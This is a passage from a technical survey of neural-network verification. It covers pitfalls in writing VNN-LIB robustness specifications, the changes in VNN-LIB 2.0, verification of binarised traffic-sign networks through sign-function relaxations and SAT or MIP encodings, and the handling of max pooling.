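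The proposer has to negate this by hand. "Every" becomes "some", the conjunction becomes a disjunction, and each strict inequality turns into a non-strict one in the other direction:

for some x′ in the box, Y_i ≥ Y_38 for at least one i ≠ 38.

Most slips in the negation leave a valid file with a different meaning.

| Slip | What the file describes | Likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No negation | An input in the box that the network assigns to class 38 | *sat*, with the original image as the counterexample |
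| `and` instead of `or` | An input on which all 42 other classes reach class 38's score | *unsat* almost everywhere |
| A separate assertion for each class | The same, because all assertions must hold together | *unsat* almost everywhere |
| Class 38 included among its rivals | Any input in the box, since Y_38 ≥ Y_38 always holds | *sat* everywhere |

The mistakes in the second and third rows are the most dangerous, because the results look like those of a very robust network. The direction of the inequalities also depends on the network. In ACAS Xu, the lowest output determines the advice to the pilot, so a rival output violates robustness when it is less than or equal to the original output.

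Higher-level languages can do the negation automatically. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two such languages, Vehicle and CAISAR. In Vehicle, the proposer writes robustness as a statement about all perturbations, and a compiler produces the queries for the verifier. CAISAR can pass one specification to many more tools.

### Boxes that contain impossible images

The definition that Postovan and Erașcu use limits only the distance from the original image. A script that follows it literally gives a pixel of value 5 the bounds −5 and 15 when ε = 10, although no image has negative brightness. To exclude impossible values, the proposer clips the bounds for a pixel of value p to max(0, p − ε) and min(255, p + ε). The Vehicle example in Cordeiro and colleagues excludes them with a separate condition that the perturbed image must be valid.

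Omitting the clipping can't produce a false proof, because the unclipped box contains the clipped one. But a tool may then return counterexamples that aren't valid images, which can make the network look less robust than it is.

Stored pixel values are whole numbers, but the file allows every real number in between, so a tool may return a counterexample with a brightness of 14.37. Cordeiro and colleagues discuss a simpler case of this mismatch, a yes-or-no input encoded as 0 or 1. A file can list the two permitted values in a disjunction, but each disjunction greatly increases the computation needed for verification, so proposers usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. At ε = 10, a pixel has up to 21 permitted whole values, and listing them for 2,700 inputs is infeasible. Anyone who needs a counterexample that is a real image can round the tool's answer to whole numbers and run the network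 again. If the rounded image is still misclassified, it is a genuine violation. If not, a whole-number counterexample may still exist elsewhere in the permitted range.

A wrong pixel scale does more damage. The traffic-sign benchmark states its radii in brightness levels, from 1 to 15, whereas the ViT benchmark's radius of 1/255 assumes a scale from 0 to 1. If a proposer applies a radius of 1 to a network that expects values from 0 to 1, the box contains every possible image and nearly every instance is *sat*. The opposite mistake, applying 1/255 to a network that expects values from 0 to 255, allows a change of only 1/255 of a brightness level, so nearly every instance is *unsat*.

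### Ties

The inequality Y_i ≥ Y_38 counts a tie as a violation, but a classifier may still pick class 38 when there is a tie. If its code returns the first of several equal maxima, as NumPy's argmax does, a tie for the highest score changes the label only when it involves a lower-numbered class, such as class 12. The exact description of a label change would then use ≥ for classes 0 to 37 and > for classes 39 to 42. For an image of class 0, every comparison would use >.

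In most networks, the choice between ≥ and > hardly matters, because two scores with many decimal places are rarely equal. In a fully binarised network, the last layer adds up terms that are each −1 or +1, so the scores are whole numbers and ties are common. If the layer has no bias, every score is a sum of the same number of terms, so the scores are all odd or all even. The margin can then be 0 or 2 but nothing in between, so changing ≥ to > moves the boundary of the property by 2.

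The non-strict version is the cautious choice, since a proof also rules out ties. Its drawback is that the deployed classifier still returns the original label on some counterexamples. Strict inequalities also carry the risk that a tool can't read them. According to Ladner and colleagues, the parser of Agate, a new tool in 2026, did not support them at the time of the competition. A proposer can keep ≥ for compatibility as long as the benchmark's description defines a tie as a violation.

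### Decimal bounds

Whole numbers such as 14 and 34 can be stored exactly in binary, but most decimal fractions cannot. On a scale from 0 to 1, brightness level 34 is 34/255 = 0.13333…, and a script that prints eight decimals writes the upper bound as 0.13333333. The network receives the closest single-precision number to 34/255, which is about 0.13333334029. An attack that raises the pixel to exactly level 34 is therefore outside the box by about 0.00000001.

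This became more important in 2026, when the competition started checking counterexample inputs against the bounds with no tolerance. A counterexample in the corner of the box, where attacks often end up, can fail the check because of the last printed digit. The problem is worse for an input that the property fixes at a single value. If its lower and upper bounds are both 0.13333333, no single-precision number equals that value exactly, so a checker that reads the bounds in double precision would reject every counterexample.

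The simplest fix is to leave the scaling in the network file, so that the bounds are whole brightness levels, as in the traffic-sign files. Otherwise, the proposer should compute each bound in the network's number format and print it with 17 significant digits, which a double-precision parser reads back unchanged.

### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left open

Most of these traps would exist in any format, but VNN-LIB 1.0 added some of its own. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four shortcomings of version 1.0. It had no formal syntax, so tools implemented incompatible variants. It could describe only one network with one input and one output. It didn't let the proposer specify number types, although networks run in floating-point arithmetic while many verifiers treat them as functions on real numbers. It also had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a tool interpreted a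 file correctly.

Experts disagree about what version 1.0 allowed. Roy and colleagues say it had the same arithmetic operations as 2.0, but Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic constraints. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar or standard parser, so in practice a proposer could use only what the competing tools accepted.

Proposers worked around the limits by moving parts of the property into the network. LinearizeNN, a benchmark on an aircraft-taxiing controller, asks whether the network's output stays close to a linear function of its input:

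A·x + b + U_lb ≤ Y ≤ A·x + b + U_ub,

where A and b define the linear function and U_lb and U_ub the permitted deviation. This constraint relates outputs to inputs. The proposers therefore added a connection that copies the inputs to the output side of the network, followed by a linear layer that computes the comparison, so that the property file only had to bound outputs.

In the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, the original network predicts power flows using only matrix multiplications and ReLU. VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions, so the proposers attached a second part to the network that uses sine, cosine, squares and sigmoid functions to calculate how far a prediction violates the physical constraints. A tool that could handle the original network may fail on the combined network because of operations that belong to the property.

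To state a property that involves several networks, the proposer had to use a similar trick and merge them into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier then can't share bounds between two copies of the same network, and that nobody deploys the merged file.

### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and the 2026 competition was the first to use it. A file now starts with its version number and declares each network before the assertions. If the network for images of 30 by 30 pixels takes one image at a time with the channels last, the example becomes:

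```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input X float32 [1,30,30,3])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,43]))

(assert (<= X[0,29,29,2] 34.0))
(assert (>= X[0,29,29,2] 14.0))
...
(assert (or (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,38]) ... (>= Y[0,42] Y[0,38])))
```

X_2699, the blue value in the last row and column, is now written X[0,29,29,2]. Because the file declares the input's shape, a type checker can reject a network that expects the channels first, which was impossible in version 1.0. The checker can't detect swapped rows and columns in a square image, since the shape stays the same. The proposer still has to negate the property by hand.

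The declared number type also changes the problem. With `float32`, the problem is about the network in single-precision arithmetic. With `real`, the proposer explicitly allows tools to treat the network as a function on real numbers and accepts that a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Many current verifiers reason about real numbers, so `real` describes their results more accurately, but `float32` is closer to what a user wants to know.

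A file can also declare several networks, networks with several inputs or outputs, and the values of hidden layers. It can mark two declarations as the same network, or as networks with the same structure but different weights, so that a tool can reuse its bounds. The LinearizeNN constraint no longer needs extra layers, because an assertion can combine inputs and outputs. The ml4acopf constraint still needs them, because the grammar covers addition, subtraction and multiplication but not sines or cosines.

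The standard comes with a shared parser and type checker in C++, with bindings for Python and Julia, which removes the main cause of tools reading the same problem differently. The meaning of the network itself is less certain, because Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any network format must specify, and ONNX doesn't yet specify these things formally. A working group formed in 2024 is developing semantics for a subset of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

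All 24 benchmarks on the regular track in 2026 came in both versions, and four of the six on the extended track came only in version 2.0. Tools used the old version when the new one contained a construct they didn't support. The organisers want to move entirely to 2.0 in 2027, so for now a proposer who needs only local robustness should supply both versions and generate them from the same script.

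### Checks before release

A proposer can catch most of these mistakes by running a few short tests on the finished files instead of on the variables inside the script that produced them.

1. **Evaluate the original image.** Load the exported network, run it on the original image and compare all 43 scores with those from the training framework. Then confirm that the image lies inside the box and does not satisfy the disjunction. This exposes an export in training mode, a wrong label, missing preprocessing and a missing negation. If the bounds are unclipped, their midpoints should reproduce the image exactly, which also tests the order of the inputs.
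2. **Test a known violation.** In a copy of the file, widen the bounds to the full pixel range and insert an image that the network assigns to another class. It must satisfy every assertion. If the file says `and` where it should say `or`, this test almost always fails.
3. **Run an attack at the real radius.** Check any counterexample with a separate program that reads the bounds from the property file. Then count the results over the whole benchmark: if the attack succeeds on every image, or on none even at the largest radius, the pixel scale is the first thing to check.
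4. **Compare two runtimes.** Run the original images and any counterexamples in the training framework and in ONNX Runtime, which the competition uses as its reference. In 2026 the organisers fixed ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a processor without graphics acceleration. If the difference between the runtimes is as large as the margin on some input, the answer there depends on the software.
5. **Parse with two tools.** The Python package vnnlib can replace the competition's own parsing script, so a proposer can load each file with both and compare the results. For the example above, both should return 2,700 pairs of bounds and 42 alternatives. DNNV, a framework that runs several verifiers on the same network and property, extends the test to the tools themselves, and any contradiction between a proof and a valid counterexample needs an explanation before release.
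6. **Record the versions.** Publish the ONNX version, the VNN-LIB version and the random seed with the files. Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes omit the first two, although the meaning of a query depends on both.

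## Binarised convolutions and the sign activation

Most tools can still fail on a problem file that passes all of these checks, because of the layers in the network. The traffic-sign networks are binarised, meaning most of their weights and activations can only be −1 or +1. This makes the networks small and fast, but it also makes bound propagation and gradient-based attacks much less effective.

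### What the layer computes

A convolution slides a small filter over the image and computes, at each position, a weighted sum of the values under the filter. In a binarised convolution, every weight is −1 or +1. So is every input, because the layer first applies the sign function:

sign(z) = +1 if z ≥ 0, and −1 if z < 0.

Software packages differ on the sign of exactly zero, which matters for the traffic-sign results. Each product in the sum is +1 if the input agrees with the weight and −1 if it doesn't. If A of the n inputs agree, the sum is A − (n − A) = 2A − n, so a processor can compare bits and count matches instead of multiplying. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which binarised networks ran up to 58 times faster than ordinary ones and used 32 times less memory.

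The first layer is usually an exception. It has binary weights but receives the real pixel values, because binarising the image drastically reduces accuracy, according to Postovan and Erașcu.

One of the simplest networks in Postovan and Erașcu (2023), *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, has two binarised convolutions and a fully connected output layer. It takes colour images of 30 by 30 pixels and classifies 81.54% of the German test images correctly. Its 1,005,584 weights take up 123 KiB, compared with 3,932 KiB at 32 bits each.

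| Layer | Terms in each sum | Number of sums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First convolution, 3 × 3 filters | 27 pixel values | 12,544 |
| Second convolution, 2 × 2 filters | 64 signs | 23,328 |
| Output layer | 23,328 signs | 43 |

The network applies sign to the results of both convolutions, so a verifier has to deal with 35,872 sign neurons.

### The tightest linear bounds on sign

Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, so that the neuron is unstable. Over this range, the graph of sign consists of two flat pieces, at −1 to the left of zero and at +1 from zero onwards. A straight line above the graph must be at least −1 at z = l and at least +1 from z = 0 to z = u. The lowest such lines are y = 1 and the line through (l, −1) and (0, 1). From below, the best lines are y = −1 and the line through (0, −1) and (u, 1). The output y therefore satisfies

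−1 ≤ y ≤ 1, y ≤ 1 − 2z/l, and y ≥ 2z/u − 1.

As Amir and colleagues point out, these four lines enclose a trapezoid, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. No linear bounds on this neuron alone can be tighter.

At z = 0, the trapezoid allows every output from −1 to 1, a gap of 2 for any l and u. The triangle relaxation of ReLU has a gap of −ul/(u − l) at zero, which is 0.5 over [−1, 1] but only 0.005 over [−0.01, 0.01]. Averaged over [l, u], each gap is half its value at zero, so the sign gap is always 1, while the ReLU gap shrinks as the range narrows.

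Fast tools bound each activation with one line below and one above. For sign, any line y ≥ αz − 1 with α between 0 and 2/u is a valid lower bound. With α = 0, the bound is just y ≥ −1. With the largest α and u = 0.01, the slope is 200, so the line multiplies any looseness in the bounds on z by 200, whereas ReLU slopes never exceed 1. The steep line is also loose far from zero. If l = −0.1, it falls to −21 at the left end, although sign never goes below −1.

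Amir and colleagues give a small example in which x lies in [−1, 1] and the output is

y = sign(3x + 1) + sign(−4x + 2).

Intervals give y ≥ −2, and a linear program over the two trapezoids gives y ≥ −8/9. The true minimum is 0, because the first neuron outputs −1 only when x < −1/3 and the second only when x > 1/2, so they can't both output −1. Splitting on the first neuron gives this exact bound. If it outputs −1, then x < −1/3, so the second neuron outputs +1 and y = 0. If it outputs +1, y cannot be below 0.

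### How the loss adds up over a filter

In the small traffic-sign network, a first-layer filter adds and subtracts 27 pixel values, so a perturbation radius of one brightness level can move the sum by up to 27 in either direction. A neuron is unstable if its sum on the original image is less than 27 from zero.

If 6 of the 64 inputs to a second-layer neuron are unstable, the other 58 contribute a fixed total, and the six can shift it by up to 6 either way. If each fixed contribution were independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the six could change the sign in about 56% of cases. Instability in 9% of the first layer would then make more than half of the second layer unstable. By contrast, six unstable ReLU neurons with inputs in [−0.01, 0.01] and weights of ±1 could change the total by at most 0.06.

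The output layer adds up these losses. The margin between two classes depends only on the positions where their weights differ, and each of these positions adds +2 or −2. If more than half of the neurons at these positions are unstable, interval bounds can't prove robustness, because the unstable neurons could outweigh the stable ones even if every stable neuron favoured the correct class. This is only a rough estimate because trained weights aren't random, but it explains how a small perturbation can make the bounds useless after two layers.

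Shrinking the input region leaves a ReLU network with fewer unstable neurons and smaller gaps at those that remain. In a sign network, it also reduces the number of unstable neurons, but each remaining one still has a gap of 2. Splitting on a neuron, which fixes its output, is therefore usually better than halving a pixel's range.

Amir and colleagues tested both strategies on a binarised network for handwritten digits. Their tool solved 458 of 500 instances when it split on sign neurons and 218 when it halved input ranges. Part of this difference would appear in any image network, whatever its activation functions.

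Stable sign neurons are easier to handle than stable ReLU neurons because they output a constant, whereas a ReLU neuron that is always on passes the whole range of its input to the next layer. If the radius is small enough that every first-layer neuron is stable, the rest of the network is constant over the box and the proof is finished after one layer.

### Attacks without a gradient

The derivative of sign is zero everywhere except at z = 0, where it doesn't exist. By the chain rule, the gradient of the margin with respect to a pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, where each path contributes the product of the derivatives along it. In the traffic-sign networks, every path passes through a sign activation, so the gradient is zero. A PGD attack that uses the true gradient stays where it starts, and restarting it amounts to random sampling.

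Training by gradient descent has the same problem. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which applies sign when computing the output but treats it as the identity, with derivative 1, when computing the gradient. An attack can use the same substitute, but the result is not the gradient of the actual network. The network's margin changes only in jumps, so a step in the direction the substitute gives may leave the margin unchanged or even raise it.

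A common substitute passes the gradient only if z lies between −1 and 1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, replaced this cut-off with 1 − tanh²(z), the derivative of a smooth approximation to sign. This raised the attack's success rate on a small convolutional network from 19.82% to 23.25%. They then added a scale factor inside the tanh and adjusted it in each training epoch to make the attack as strong as possible.

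Jia and Rinard also had an exact verifier, so they could count the counterexamples that the attacks missed. They trained one network for a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with the abrupt cut-off. It classified 22.79% of the test images correctly under attack, but only 11.13% were robust, so about half of the images that survived the attack had a counterexample. For a network trained with the adjusted tanh, the figures were 24.69% and 20.08%, so about one in five surviving images had a counterexample. They attacked each network with the gradient used in its training, so some of the improvement may come from the network rather than the attack.

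A benchmark proposer who uses an attack to filter out easy counterexamples should therefore trust it less on a binarised network. Exporting the network to ONNX can weaken the attack further, because the file stores only the forward computation, not the substitute gradient used in training. A tool that automatically differentiates the loaded file gets zero gradients unless its developers have replaced the derivative of sign.

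### One neuron as a counting constraint

Since the output of a binary neuron depends only on how many inputs agree with their weights, logic can describe it exactly. Take a neuron with five binary inputs and weights +1, −1, +1, +1 and −1. Let it output +1 when its sum is at least 0.4. (The threshold need not be zero, because batch normalisation can shift it.) With A agreements, the condition is

2A − 5 ≥ 0.4, or A ≥ 2.7.

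A is a whole number, so this is the same as A ≥ 3. Now let the Boolean variable x_i be true when input i is +1. An input with weight +1 agrees when x_i is true, and one with weight −1 agrees when x_i is false. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least three of the following five statements are true:

x_1, not x_2, x_3, x_4, not x_5.

This is called a cardinality constraint, and it involves no relaxation or rounding error. A solver can use it in both directions. Once three statements are true, the output must be +1. If the output has to be +1 and two statements are false, the other three must be true. Ordinary bound propagation makes only the first kind of inference.

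The network becomes a conjunction of such constraints, one per neuron. Further constraints define the allowed perturbations and require the class to change. If a solver finds an assignment that satisfies all the constraints, that assignment describes a counterexample.

### Encodings for general-purpose solvers

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, introduced an exact Boolean encoding of this kind. Satisfiability (SAT) solvers expect clauses, so the encoding converts each constraint with a sequential counter. This adds auxiliary variables r(i, j), which are true when at least j of the first i statements are true. Each follows from earlier ones:

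r(i, j) holds if r(i−1, j) holds, or if statement i is true and r(i−1, j−1) holds.

The experiments used fully connected networks on handwritten digits, with 200 instances per dataset and radius. At a radius of one brightness level on plain digits, the SAT encoding solved 180 instances and an integer-programming encoding solved 130. Digits with photographs in the background were harder, and the encodings solved only 104 and 70 of them at a radius of 5.

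A refined search split the formula after the first block of layers. The solver used the first part to generate a pattern of activations and the second to check whether that pattern could lead to a wrong class. If it couldn't, the solver excluded every pattern that failed for the same reason. This raised the number of hard instances solved from 104 to 116, but on plain digits the search solved slightly fewer instances than the direct encoding.

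The experiments covered greyscale images and ten classes, without convolutions. Large filters would also make the encoding huge, because a counter for n statements and a threshold of b needs on the order of n·b auxiliary variables. In the small traffic-sign network, comparing two classes involves about 11,700 statements if their weights differ at half of the positions. With a threshold near half that number, the counter needs some 68 million variables for each of the 42 rival classes.

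Researchers soon looked for smaller encodings. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) used methods from hardware verification and factored out counting steps that several neurons share. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) used cardinality networks, which count by merging and sorting. Their size grows as n·log²b, or about 2 million for the same comparison, ignoring constant factors.

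Boolean encodings also check a slightly different property, because they treat pixels as whole numbers. Jia and Rinard represent a pixel with k possible values by k − 1 Boolean variables that switch on in a fixed order, so a radius of 10 brightness levels requires up to 20 variables per pixel. A whole-number counterexample also violates the property in a VNN-LIB file, but a proof for whole-number pixels might not hold for the real values that the file allows in between.

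Mixed-integer programming can keep the pixels real. It represents a sign neuron by a variable d that must be 0 or 1, with output v = 2d − 1 and the constraints

z ≥ l(1 − d) and z ≤ u·d.

If d = 1, z lies between 0 and u, and if d = 0, it lies between l and 0. Both values of d are allowed at z = 0, so an exact encoding needs a small offset. Optimisers usually begin by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. Substituting d = (v + 1)/2 into the two constraints then gives the sloping sides of the trapezoid, so the optimiser starts with the same gap of 2 and has to close it by splitting.

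Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) are more optimistic about this approach in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*. They tested it on digit classifiers and an aircraft collision-avoidance controller and compared its runtime with that of verifiers for full-precision networks. They concluded that faster verification might justify the extra difficulty of training binarised networks.

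### Sign constraints in Marabou

Pure SAT encodings can't easily handle networks that mix binary and real-valued layers, such as the traffic-sign networks. Amir and colleagues therefore added support for the sign activation to Marabou, a verifier that builds on Reluplex. Marabou solves the linear parts of the problem and corrects sign neurons whose output doesn't match their input. When that isn't enough, it splits a neuron into the cases z < 0 with output −1 and z ≥ 0 with output +1. It gives priority to early neurons whose range is roughly symmetric around zero, so that both cases are about equally hard.

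The digit network had 784 inputs, six small blocks and 90% accuracy, and each instance had a limit of 5,000 seconds on eight cores. The count of 458 solved instances probably overstates what the method can do. Half of the instances had radii between 1 and 15, although the paper gives image brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network used that scale, the perturbation boxes with those radii contained every possible image.

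The results also suggest that linear relaxations of sign contribute little. Marabou solved slightly more instances overall with either the linear program or the faster single-line bounds switched off, although both techniques helped on some *unsat* instances.

A second network followed the XNOR-Net design, which combines binarised convolutions with max pooling. It had two convolutions, with three and two filters, and correctly classified 70.97% of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Marabou solved 203 of 300 instances, with a limit of two hours each. The 138 proofs took 9 seconds on average and the 65 counterexamples about 22 minutes, whereas on ReLU networks counterexamples are usually faster to find than proofs.

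Postovan and Erașcu wrote that they couldn't use this extension because it did not support binarised convolutions. That is hard to reconcile with the XNOR-Net experiment, since Amir and colleagues treat a convolution as a special case of a weighted sum. The obstacle may have been a particular layer or file format. Marabou returned answers for some of the traffic-sign instances in the 2023 competition.

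### Solvers that count natively

Jia and Rinard modified a SAT solver to handle cardinality constraints directly. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps each constraint whole and counts how many of its statements are true or false so far. This made verification more than a hundred times faster than with the original solver. They also trained convolutional networks to be easy to verify, and could then check them on the complete MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets without any timeouts.

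The table compares the paper's larger network with a real-valued network of the same architecture. The real-valued results come from earlier work, which tested only the first 1,000 images.

| Task and radius | Binarised: accuracy / proved robust / mean time | Real-valued: accuracy / proved robust / mean time | Real-valued timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.46% / 91.68% / 0.11 s | 98.95% / 95.6% / 157 s | 0 |
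| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.36% / 77.59% / 0.12 s | 97.54% / 59.6% / 204 s | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35% / 30.49% / 0.18 s | 61.41% / 41.4% / 366 s | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00% / 22.55% / 0.18 s | 42.81% / 19.8% / 422 s | 5.4% |

The difference in speed is very large, even if some of it is due to different hardware. The robustness figures are less clear, because the binarised network's higher proved share in two rows could be due to timeouts. At 0.3 on MNIST, the real-valued network might be robust on as many as 83.7% of the images. The binarised network is also less accurate in every row, by 14 percentage points in one case.

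Rounding the input also simplifies the encoding. Jia and Rinard round each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step before the first layer, and for adversarially trained networks the step can be twice the perturbation radius. The allowed range of a pixel then contains at most two rounded values, so one Boolean variable per pixel is enough. Because the rounding is part of the network, the proof is valid for real-valued pixels, but networks without this step don't get the simpler encoding.

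### Checked proofs and branching on general functions

Users still have to take an *unsat* answer from these solvers on trust. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that handles cardinality constraints directly and records each step of its reasoning. A separate program, which the team proved correct down to its machine code, checks these steps.

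They used the 960 instances from the 2019 work on quantitative verification, 125 of which are *unsat*. Their solver solved all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the 500-second time limit. RoundingSat, a solver for a more general kind of counting constraint, solved 123, but its checker confirmed only 67 in time. The proofs also exposed a bug in the new solver, which sometimes derived wrong conclusions after reversing a constraint. The team reports that this bug would have been hard to find with conventional testing.

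The competition still lacks machine-checkable proofs like these, but these cover a narrower class of problem. Every value in the network is binary, including the inputs, and the radius is the number of input bits that may flip. The traffic-sign networks have real-valued inputs, and two of the three also use batch normalisation with real parameters, so neither the solver nor its proof format applies directly to any of them.

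Competition tools use a more general approach. According to the description of α,β-CROWN in Ladner and colleagues, its GenBaB component extends branch and bound from ReLU to general nonlinear functions. For a smooth function such as sigmoid, each split narrows the gap, and the tool may have to split again. Sign needs only one split if that split is at zero, because sign is constant on either side. A split anywhere else leaves one part that contains zero, with the same gap of 2. The description lists ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, trigonometric functions and pooling as examples of supported functions, but doesn't mention sign.

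Even a split at zero helps most when it also stabilises neurons in later layers, which is less likely when a filter has many other unstable inputs.

### Cheap to run, expensive to verify

A binarised network runs in a single pass of bit comparisons and counts, but a verifier has to account for every pattern of signs that can occur in the box. Binarising a network doesn't reduce the number of neurons. The small traffic-sign network takes up 1/32 of the space of its 32-bit version, but each unstable neuron now has a gap of 2.

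Binary weights alone don't make exact methods fast either. Jia and Rinard first trained their larger network for MNIST at a radius of 0.3 without trying to keep the counting thresholds low. MiniSatCS needed an average of 2,443 seconds per image, with a one-hour limit. They then added a training penalty on high thresholds, which reduced the average threshold from 148.3 to 2.7 and the average time to 0.005 seconds, but accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. Low thresholds speed up the solver because a few inputs are often enough to determine a neuron's output.

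Setting weights to zero also speeds up verification, because it removes terms from the sums, but the speedup depends on which layers contain the zeros. In two versions of a smaller MNIST network, 81% and 84% of the weights were zero. The first had most of its zeros in a large fully connected layer, with only 16% and 40% of the weights in its two convolutions set to zero, and verification took 756 seconds per image. In the second, about 90% of the weights in both convolutions were zero, and verification took 0.002 seconds per image.

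The traffic-sign networks don't have these advantages. Postovan and Erașcu kept the number of parameters low partly to make verification easier, but none of the weights are zero, so every output score in the small network is a sum of all 23,328 signs.

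## Max pooling and batch normalisation

The two larger traffic-sign networks also have max pooling and batch normalisation between their binarised convolutions. Postovan and Erașcu list both among the layers that challenge current verifiers, although their list also includes fully connected layers, which verifiers have handled since Reluplex. Max pooling is nonlinear, so a verifier has to relax it or split it into cases. After training, batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each value. Most of the difficulty it causes comes from software and the layers around it.

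### One window under interval bounds

Max pooling divides each channel into small windows, usually of 2 by 2 values, and keeps the largest value in each. This shrinks the later layers. In the smallest traffic-sign network, which has no pooling, the output layer has 1,003,104 weights. A 2-by-2 pool in front of that layer would reduce that to 232,544.

Suppose that the four values in a window have these ranges over the perturbation box:

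a ∈ [1, 3], b ∈ [2, 4], c ∈ [0, 1], d ∈ [−1, 0.5].

If the lower bound of one value is at least as high as the upper bounds of all the others, the pool always outputs that value and the verifier loses no precision. Here b always exceeds c and d, but a may exceed b, so the output is y = max(a, b). If halving the radius also halved the ranges, a would lie in [1.5, 2.5] and b in [2.5, 3.5], so y would always equal b.

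At the full radius, interval bounds take the highest lower bound and the highest upper bound, giving y ∈ [2, 4]. This is the exact range of y, because both ends can occur, but it does not capture how y depends on a and b. If a later layer subtracts b from y, as can happen when a connection skips the pool, intervals give y − b ∈ [−2, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], because y is never below b and exceeds it by at most 3 − 2 = 1.

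### Max pooling as three ReLUs

A tool that supports only ReLU can still handle max pooling, because

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

If b is larger, the ReLU adds the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing. For a 2-by-2 window, this takes three ReLUs:

p = a + ReLU(b − a), q = c + ReLU(d − c), y = p + ReLU(q − p).

The first ReLU has an input in [−1, 3], so it is unstable. The second has an input in [−2, 0.5] and is also unstable, although neither c nor d can be the largest value in the window. Whether the third is unstable depends on how the tool computes bounds. If it bounds p and q directly as maxima, it gets p ∈ [2, 4] and q ∈ [0, 1], so q − p is always negative and the third ReLU is off. If it applies plain interval arithmetic to the rewritten formulas, it gets p ∈ [1, 6] and q ∈ [0, 1.5], which makes the third ReLU unstable too. The window then has three unstable neurons, although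 only the comparison between a and b can affect the maximum. A tool can avoid this by discarding c and d before it rewrites the pool.

The rewriting can add many neurons. VGGNet16 has about 13.6 million ReLU neurons and roughly 1.5 million pooling windows, so it would gain 4.6 million ReLUs, about a third more.

The triangle relaxation of the first ReLU gives a linear upper bound on the pool:

y ≤ a + 3(b − a + 1)/4 = 0.25a + 0.75b + 0.75.

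Together with y ≥ b, this puts y − b in [0, 1], which is the true range. But for y alone, the linear bound is looser than the interval bound. It reaches 4.5 at a = 3 and b = 4, where the true maximum is 4, because the relaxation uses the range of b − a but not the separate limits on a and b. Tools should therefore keep both bounds.

Mixed-integer programming can encode the pool directly, with a variable for each remaining candidate that is 1 if that candidate wins. For the window above, the constraints are

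w_a + w_b = 1, y ≥ a, y ≥ b, y ≤ a + 3(1 − w_a), y ≤ b + (1 − w_b).

The constant 3 is the most by which b can exceed a, and 1 is the most by which a can exceed b. If w_a = 1, the constraints force y = a, and if w_b = 1, they force y = b. When the optimiser lets w_a and w_b take fractional values, the constraints imply the same upper bound as the triangle, so this encoding is initially no tighter. Splitting on which input is larger makes the pool linear in each case.

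If every input is either +1 or -1, max pooling is a logical "or". Its output is +1 exactly when at least one input is +1, and a SAT encoding can express this in five short clauses for a 2-by-2 window.

Average pooling needs no special treatment, because the average of four values is a weighted sum with weights of 1/4. A verifier treats it as another convolution and adds no unstable neurons. In a binarised network, however, averaging four signs can give −0.5, 0 or 0.5, which are not binary values.

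### Tighter bounds for max pooling

Two other upper bounds, y ≤ 0.5b + 2 and y ≤ 0.5a + b − 0.5, are reasonable alternatives to the one from the triangle and are also valid over the whole box. All three bounds equal 3.5 at the centre of the box, so they are equally tight on average, but the highest value allowed for y is 4.5 with the triangle bound, 4 with the first alternative and 5 with the second. Which one works best depends on what later layers do with y.

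*Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) introduced linear bounds for max pooling that are the tightest possible for each neuron considered alone. On networks with max pooling, the paper's tool, Ti-Lin, certified radii up to 253.54% larger than earlier tools did. On networks without pooling that used sigmoid-like activations, a different set of new bounds increased the certified radius by up to 63.70%. This suggests that the earlier bounds for max pooling left more room for improvement.

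A later tool, MaxLin, also tightens the linear approximation of max pooling. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested it on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*. It certified radii up to 110.60% larger than those certified by the tools they compared it with, and ran up to 5.13 times as fast. An improvement of 110.60% would raise a certified radius from 0.010 to about 0.021. All of these figures are maxima, so a typical network may gain much less. Ti-Lin's larger percentage comes from a comparison with different tools, so it doesn't show that Ti-Lin is the better method.

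### What the VGGNet16 result shows

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGGNet16 instances in 2026, despite the network's size and its max pooling. According to Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. Nine tools listed the benchmark among their entries, but the other five settled no instance. One of them was SuperSimple, which does no splitting and ran without a graphics processor.

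The smallest perturbations change a single pixel, which helps to explain the proofs. The network's first two convolutions use 3-by-3 filters, so one pixel can affect at most a 5-by-5 patch in each of 64 channels. Those patches touch 576 of the 802,816 windows in the first pooling layer, or 0.07%. The other windows receive constants, so their outputs are exact. The change spreads and can reach every position by the last pool, but a verifier has far fewer undecided neurons than the size of the network suggests.

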